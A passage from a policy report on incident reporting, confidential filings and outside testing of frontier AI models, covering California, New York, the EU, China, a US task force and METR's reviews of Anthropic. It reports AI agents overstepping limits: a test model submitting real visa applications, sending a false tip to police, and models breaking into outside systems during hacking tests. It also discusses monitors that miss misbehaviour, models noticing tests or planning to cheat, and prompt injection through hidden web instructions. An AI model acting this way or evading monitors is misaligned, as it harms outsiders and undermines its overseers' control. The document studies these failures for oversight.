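SB 53's weakness is that no official automatically sees the text a developer removes. The developer must keep the original but need not file it, whereas under the federal FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would receive a complete copy. California's attorney general could demand the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the developer had removed too much.

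The redaction clause covers only what developers publish, so it gives them no right to black out parts of an incident report filed with the Office of Emergency Services. This limit is sensible because the exemption from public-records requests already keeps the report from competitors.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the act closely follows California's SB 53. It differs mainly in three ways. Large developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and handles their confidential records. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones.

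The shorter deadline may not give a company enough time to find out what went wrong, since it has only three days. But officials can do more about an attack that is still under way than about one that ended two weeks ago, and the company can send details later.

Illinois enacted a similar law, S.B. 315, in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) says it is based on the California and New York laws and suggests the three could become a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of consensus and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer that operates nationwide will probably use one reporting process that meets the strictest deadline.

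### The EU's private documentation

The EU's AI Act requires developers to prepare a much fuller private record of training data than the public summary. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask. The documentation has to cover:

- the type and origin of the data, and the number of data points
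- how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data
- how it looked for unsuitable sources and for bias
- how it trained and tested the model, with the results
- the computing power and energy it used.

The private documentation must explain how developers chose their data, which the public form does not require. An AI Office official could use it to find out why a model's training data contains so little Welsh, information that a Welsh-speaking researcher could not get from the public form. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

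Providers of systemic-risk models must also document their tests in more detail and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed at least in part, gives specific deadlines for a first report:

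| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code therefore covers the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. It would probably also cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although a developer could argue that the act does not yet apply to a model it is still testing and has not put on the EU market.

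Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must include the legal basis, purpose and deadline in its request, and it can fine a company that supplies false or misleading answers.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article makes an exception where the Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

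### China's duty to explain training data

Chinese officials could ask about training data before American or European officials had comparable powers. On 13 July 2023, eight days before the White House pledge, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August.

Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a generative AI service. The provider must explain, as the inspectors require, the source, scale and type of its training data, the rules for labelling it, and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give technical help. Inspectors may not disclose business secrets or personal information they learn during an inspection.

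The labelling rules are the instructions a company gives to people who mark answers as good or bad, so they show what behaviour the company is trying to teach. They would be useful to an official who wants to know why a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, but not to an American author.

That official's interest points to the main difference in purpose. The Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers should have people check at least 4,000 random items of training data and ensure that at least 96% are acceptable. Some of the banned content, such as incitement to violence, would worry any government, but much of the rest is political.

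China's requirement is therefore good evidence that a state can make developers explain their data in private. It helps little in judging whether the public benefits, because the authorities publish lists of registered services but not the explanations behind them. The Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that attacked another company during internal testing.

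### What Washington demanded in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model.

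The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". The statement applies to all AI companies (published in full in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Only ten days earlier, the administration had agreed with the leading developers on self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

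The task force's statement is weaker than the word "mandate" suggests. Curi and colleagues point out that it does not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The statement cites no statute, does not define "incident" and gives no instructions for filing a report. On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), members did not discuss new laws or rules. They asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system through which companies can report breaches, hacks and other problems.

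Companies still have reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the FTC, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that month. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. But a future administration could drop the demand even more easily than Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which at least rested on an act of Congress.

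On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published the best definition so far of what companies should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. These limits can be implicit, and the agent doesn't have to harm anyone. The visa applications and the Hugging Face attack both fit this definition. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

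The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, for example with instructions hidden on a web page, because the agencies count such actions as instructed. That is reasonable for engineers looking for the cause of a failure, but a government building a reporting system would want to hear about these cases too.

"Notify Government" is the ninth of the agencies' ten practices, all of which are voluntary. Their guidance has the broadest definition of an incident, while SB 53, which companies must follow, has one of the narrowest.

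| Measure | What a company must report or explain | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injuries, catastrophes and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | A yearly summary without company names |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report |
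| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, and full documentation on request | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code | AI Office and national authorities | No incident reports as a matter of course |
| China's Interim Measures | Training data, labelling rules and algorithms | When inspectors ask | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Lists of registered services |
| US federal demand | "Incidents", without a definition | "Immediately" | The task force, until Michael's system is ready | Whatever companies publish |

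### A proposal to disclose how AI builds AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies should also disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The aim is to give the US government a closer look at AI's role in that work while the task force decides how to deal with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

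Such proposals reflect a concern that AI could do most of the research that improves AI, and that progress could then speed up faster than anyone can check the results. Singer and colleagues list this among the problems that California will have to address. Existing filings would give only indirect warning of such an acceleration. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company could write one without disclosing how many of its experiments AI agents design or run.

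This information is better suited to a confidential filing than a public one. If OpenAI published that agents had halved the time it takes to test a training method, Google would learn how far ahead its rival was and perhaps where to invest. An official given the same figure in confidence would learn that safety tests might soon need to happen twice as often. But the figures would not be much use unless they were comparable. A company could report that "AI wrote 90% of our code" whether or not its engineers check every line.

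### What the filings have shown so far

Outsiders know very little about what developers have told governments in confidence. California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. The clearest public result is that SB 53 did not make OpenAI report the Hugging Face attack.

Singer and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a critical first step, because it should produce evidence on which legislators can base later rules. They add that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments concern the law's design, and neither can yet be supported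 by a record of officials reading a filing and preventing harm.

The October incidents suggest that developers should report which control failed. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures happened because companies built faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented, and that Congress could create a reporting regime in response. If Thallam is right, the most useful fact in a report is which control failed, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to include it.

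### Leaks and hacks

Developers' most obvious objection to confidential filings is that the government may not keep them confidential. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In January 2024, hackers got into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept security plans for chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything. CISA is one of the agencies that now advise AI companies to report incidents to the government.

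People can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. An official who reads OpenAI's confidential filings this year could be working for Google next year. The field is small, and by the time Singer and colleagues' report appeared, one contributor had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI, though these three may never have seen a confidential filing.

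The harm from a theft depends on what the stolen filings contain. A thief who stole all of California's incident reports would get dates and short descriptions, which might embarrass a company or reveal a weakness it had not yet fixed. The EU's documentation would be much more valuable to a thief because it explains how developers choose and filter their data. The EU reduces the risk by leaving the documentation with each developer until an authority asks for it, so there is no single collection to steal. Article 78's duty to delete data also helps, if officials follow it.

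Governments can learn about an incident without receiving model weights or a full copy of the training data, so laws can keep these most valuable secrets from agencies entirely. Rules that bar officials from joining a developer straight after reading its rivals' filings could address much of the remaining risk of leaks.

### Too many reports and too few readers

In September 2026, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). If companies filed 20,000 reports, one official spending half an hour on each would need more than five years to read them all, and serious cases could sit unread among trivial ones.

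SB 53's high threshold avoids the problem of too many reports, but the Office of Emergency Services may receive hardly any. The act tells the Office to review the reports it gets, but does not give it power to question developers or examine their systems.

A better system would sort incidents by severity. Developers could report an attack on an outside company within days, and send only monthly totals of agents' failed attempts at forbidden actions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies score the severity of incidents, but list a common scoring method as future work. Until one exists, each company would decide for itself which incidents were serious, so two companies could report the same event differently.

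Even if nobody reads a filing, it creates a dated record that investigators can check later, and a company that must sign an account of an incident has a reason to find out what happened. But these benefits are much weaker than the early warning that these laws are supposed to provide.

### How public-records laws protect business secrets

The exemption for business secrets in the US Freedom of Information Act should keep competitors from getting a developer's filings by requesting them. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The ruling ended many courts' requirement that a company prove disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Federal agencies must also generally warn a company before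 releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop the release.

This protection may not apply to the October demand, because the task force gave no assurance of privacy and told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The Court did not decide whether commercial information can be confidential without such an assurance. Michael could settle this by stating in the new reporting system which parts of a report the government will keep private.

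EU institutions must refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's SB 53 exempts entire incident reports from public-records requests without weighing the public interest, even if the reports contain no secrets.

### When secrecy hides bad news

A blanket exemption from disclosure protects embarrassing failures as well as valuable methods. For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some makers of medical devices report malfunctions to a database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that in one year the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctioning surgical staplers, while the public one had reports of 84 injuries or deaths. Surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers much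 safer than they were. The FDA then ended the programme and published the data.

Officials may also prefer secrecy for their own reasons, such as hiding a warning they ignored. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. There may be good security reasons to hide some of the tests, but without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were hard to pass.

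The best argument for secrecy is that companies will report more if their reports cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is convincing for near-misses, which a company could easily keep to itself. American pilots, for example, report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the accounts so that others can learn from them. Removing the company's name would protect an AI developer less, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed the report.

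The case for confidentiality is weaker when a model has harmed someone outside the company. The victim already knows that something happened, and nothing in the published accounts of the visa applications would help a competitor train a model. California's legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Both risks usually diminish once the developer has fixed the fault, but the exemption has no end date.

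California could keep near-misses and technical details confidential but, after a fixed period such as 90 days, publish the basic facts of any incident that affected outsiders. The form already asks for a short, plain statement, which the Office could release after removing any trade secrets. A developer that wanted more time would have to explain what danger remained.

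## Access for government testers, auditors and academic researchers

A confidential filing contains only what the developer decided to write. An official who reads that a model failed three of 40 hacking tests cannot tell from the filing whether the tests were hard or whether the model would have done better with more time. To find out, someone has to run the model, read the developer's internal records or question its staff. Developers give this access to a few government institutes and non-profit groups, mostly under voluntary agreements, and usually give academic researchers much less access.

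### Depths of access

Access can range from using an ordinary account to working in the developer's office. The table shows what someone could learn from each kind of access about whether a model could break into a company's network.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The product that customers use | Whether a particular trick gets the model to help with an attack | Whether a refusal means the model lacks the skill |
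| Use without safeguards | A version that rarely refuses, with filters switched off | Roughly how good the model is at hacking | Whether it did its best, and how well the safeguards work |
| Visible reasoning | The full notes a model writes before it answers, which customers often see only in summary | Whether it wrote that it was probably in a test, or planned to cheat | Anything it worked out without writing it down |
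| Weights | The model itself | Whether extra training brings out hidden skills or removes the safeguards | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Staff and documents | Internal test results, incident logs and interviews | Whether the developer follows its own procedures, and what it left out of its reports | Anything the staff don't know or don't mention |

One successful attack during ordinary use is enough to prove that a danger exists, but even a thousand failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe, because a method nobody tried might work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need to see inside the model and read about how the developer built it.

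Testers who have a model's weights still need the other kinds of access. For example, a tester could not learn from the weights that the developer had switched off its monitoring for a week, but might learn this by interviewing an engineer.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models before release. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar arrangements. Neither body has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

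In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they give government testers. OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, switched off some protections and let it read the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system. Anthropic shared prototypes of its filters and details of known weaknesses. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day of hearing about them.

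This kind of testing improves products, but it doesn't always inform the public. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it gave the models colours instead of names, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the British institute has since reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so the institute can publish news that a developer might not welcome. But the agreements are mostly not public, and outsiders cannot check who has the final say over a report.

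The US government has reportedly asked for US agencies to test new models before the British institute does. Developers often finish a model shortly before they release it, so whoever tests second may have too little time to find a flaw, or the developer too little time to fix it. Testing at the same time would avoid this.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

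#### The unpublished American framework

On 3 August 2026, the White House announced a voluntary framework for testing AI models but did not publish it. The administration did not disclose what measures it would use or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern models' ability to hack, and the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In the order behind the framework, the president asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

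The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government handed over 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

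Disclosing the test questions would be a security risk, and a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That doesn't justify hiding which models the tests cover, what result would worry officials or what happens to a model that does badly. Driving examiners publish their marking rules without telling candidates which route they will take. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening Executive Order 14409, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection applies to secret tests of the models.

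### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced the best-documented outside reviews of a developer's safety claims. It has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews show how much an outside assessment depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see.

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* and kept a fuller one private. In a section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misbehaviour. Monitoring is an important part of the last claim, and much of it happens afterwards, when automated systems look through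 records of what the models did.

#### The October review

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers, who call their review "relatively lightweight", relied entirely on the internal version of the report. This version was more complete than the public one, but they did not examine the models or Anthropic's records to check it.

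Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Those abilities will improve. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet carry out a complicated plan in secret, the low risk rating may no longer hold by the next release.

The passages Anthropic withheld made METR more worried, because they contained examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in a safeguard that Anthropic's argument depends on. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public report was misleading about the monitoring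 until METR pointed this out.

METR still could not establish that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A longer document would not necessarily have solved this, because a reviewer judging how much a monitor misses would want to try to get bad behaviour past it, or search the records for cases it overlooked.

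Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review. To its credit, it did neither, and after hearing its comments METR made only minor changes that did not alter the review's conclusions. But a developer with a veto could block a less favorable review without outsiders knowing.

#### Deeper access, and more redaction

Anthropic changed the terms while METR was preparing this review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still make them remove material in categories decided beforehand, such as customers' data and details of how it designs its models.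 METR may tell readers about a removal and say whether METR thinks it was justified.

The first results came on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

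They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. No American law requires companies to disclose this sort of information, though Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a month earlier that they do so.

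But readers can't check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did publish one useful check, in which it measured progress across models from all developers and found a rate 1.4 times the earlier one, instead of 1.9 times. The gap could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Someone with the full data might be able to decide between these explanations.

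METR used the same access to review another section of the August report, on the risk that AI could automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold is supposed to make a developer take more care, so the developer should not be the only one to judge whether its models have crossed it.

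| METR's review | What METR relied on | Anthropic's control over the text | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The report, and some internal evidence that METR had from other work | METR had no specific redactions to comment on | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Risk probably low, but the evidence was far from adequate |
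| November 2026, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, and METR could say so | Risk low, but the models may have crossed the warning threshold |

METR's May review (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report, and METR then updated the review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. A review can therefore improve the report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out its internal tests and its survey of how staff used AI. The newer terms let METR comment on such decisions, which is a considerable improvement because readers cannot judge whether it was reasonable to withhold something they have not seen.

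#### An incident that Anthropic found for METR

Preparing for an outside tester can uncover a problem before the tester starts work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, Anthropic staff putting together transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

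Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for its model Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. A reviewer with only the July account would have counted three incidents and had no reason to look for another. Because the wider search depended on Anthropic's own model, an outside team with access to the transcripts could usefully try a different method.

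#### Auditors at other companies

Other developers have also given METR internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A tester that works with several developers can compare them and depends less on any one of them.

The six companies that signed the September 2026 agreement with Trump have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for standards of control and reviews by their boards, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

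Auditors also lack a settled standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's profits against rules the whole profession knows, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra concludes that companies should make the evidence public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. This is a strong objection to relying on an auditor's private judgment, even when the auditor is honest.

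### Academic researchers

University researchers mostly study closed models through ordinary accounts. Some developers help with the cost. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, and Anthropic gives free credits to people working on AI safety. The credits pay for more prompts but normally do not give access to a model's weights, its full reasoning or a version without safeguards. Companies also pay outsiders for finding flaws, as they promised in the 2023 pledge, but these schemes often limit what participants may test or publish.

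Researchers who want more access can use an open model such as Olmo 3, and many do. Open models work well for studying how training shapes behaviour, but testing them can't show whether a closed chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people gives dangerous medical advice.

#### The risk of testing without permission

Testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service, because a researcher has to try to make the model do something the developer forbids. The developer can close the researcher's account. Midjourney did this to the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator would produce near-copies of film frames. A developer could also sue for breach of contract or, if the tests involved getting round technical barriers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law.

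Most of this work carries little risk of prosecution. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers research on subjects such as racial bias, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to support exempting researchers who test AI from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the ban did not cause their main obstacles, such as account suspensions.

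*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who do safety research in the public interest and follow rules on reporting flaws. The company would not sue them (a legal safe harbor) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Both are necessary because a researcher whose account is closed halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues.

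A criminal whom the company catches extracting instructions for a weapon might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that the company doesn't have to decide whom to believe and can't favour its friends. Under a safe harbor, the company could still act against anyone who ignored the rules, such as a researcher who published a dangerous method before the company could fix the flaw.

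*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and colleagues, also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre to pass the reports on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting schemes for many companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. These promises place little burden on developers and reveal no trade secrets, but they protect only researchers' use of the ordinary product and give them no deeper access to it.

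#### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must give approved researchers internal data for studying systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children's health. This requirement covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for providing this data took effect on 29 October 2025.

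The process has four main steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator and explains which data the project needs and why.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses who is paying, can keep the data secure and will publish the findings free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request.
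4. The regulator decides whether to change the order, and how the researcher will see the data.

The platform therefore does not choose who studies it. It can cite a trade secret to change the form of access, but not to refuse access outright. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video site recommends dieting videos to teenagers who are already unwell. The site might object to handing over its recommendation code and instead offer records of which videos it recommended to which age groups. Those records could answer the question just as well.

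It is too early to say how well this works, because early enforcement has concerned a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers collect public data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult, and that December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason. If platforms resist sharing public data, regulators should expect more resistance over internal data. The process is also slow. A regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send a request, and by then a chatbot's developer may have replaced the model.

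Article 40 can apply to some chatbots, although it was not designed for them. Grok is part of X, which already has these duties. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duties apply only after the Commission has designated a service. Researchers could then ask for records of how the service answers questions about voting or suicide, with personal details removed. Article 40 covers data, though, so it would be a poor way to get a model's weights or a version without safeguards. A law for AI developers could keep the four steps and add those kinds of access for the few projects that need them.

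### Testers who depend on the developer

The usual objection to voluntary testing is that the developer can choose a friendly tester and get rid of a difficult one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building that houses some of those companies' employees. An accountant in that position might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it did use free tokens. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

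METR's published work is good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, disagreed with the company about a warning threshold and said that the company redacted most of the best evidence. Friendship might still affect which questions its staff think of asking. The point about the number of staff is harder to answer, because six people cannot check most of what happens at a company whose models produce hundreds of millions of transcripts. In its first review of an Anthropic report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

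Gyges is clearly right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and they can order it to change what it does. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR could then do little except tell the public. The threat of bad publicity puts some pressure on a company that advertises its concern for safety, but much less on a developer that has never given outside evaluators access.

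Developers reply that they can't give everyone access. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Both points are fair. A model without safeguards would be very useful to a criminal, and if a hundred universities had one, it would probably leak. Anthropic's competitors, such as Google and OpenAI, would also like to see the data behind the November study.

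These reasons justify limiting the number of testers and controlling what they publish, but not letting the developer choose or dismiss them. Under Article 40, a regulator chooses the researchers and still protects trade secrets, and the FRONTIER Act would license auditors in the United States. Under either system, six people could be admitted to a developer's offices with the same confidentiality rules that METR accepts now, but the developer could not dismiss them for what they found.

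A regulator can also choose testers badly, because it may lack expertise or prefer testers who will not embarrass the government. The American framework shows that officials can be as secretive as companies. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that testers' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests partly protect against a poor choice of tester, whoever makes it, because a second team can run them to check the first team's results.

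## Ways to inspect or verify without handing over the secret

A regulator who reads a filing, or an auditor who works in a developer's office, learns the secret, and the developer has to trust them to keep it. Other methods let an outsider get an answer without revealing the data or the model. They reduce the conflict between disclosure and secrecy, but nearly all still require trusting someone.

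| Method | What the outsider learns | What stays hidden | Whom the outsider must trust | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from a model's answers | A hint that a text was in the training data | Everything else | Nobody | Low | False alarms and misses |
| Supervised inspection | Whatever the inspectors find | The data, from everyone but the inspectors | The developer, to show the real data | Weeks of experts' and lawyers' time | The data is incomplete or false |
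| Search tool | Whether a passage is in the data | The rest of the data | Whoever runs the tool | Storage for an index | It misses reworded text |
| Secure enclave | Test results | The model from the tester, and the test from the developer | The chip's maker, and the software | Under 5% more computing | A flaw in the chip, or the wrong model |
| Hash published in advance | That a dataset has not changed since then | The data | Almost nobody | Very low | The developer trains on something else |
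| Proof of training | That the declared data produced the model | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | From about 1% of the cost of training | Small additions escape notice |

### Guessing from a model's answers

An author can use a technique called membership inference to try to find out, without asking the developer for anything, whether a model was trained on a book. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than new text, so the tester gives the model a passage and measures how much probability it assigned to each word. Unusually high probabilities suggest that the passage was in the training data.

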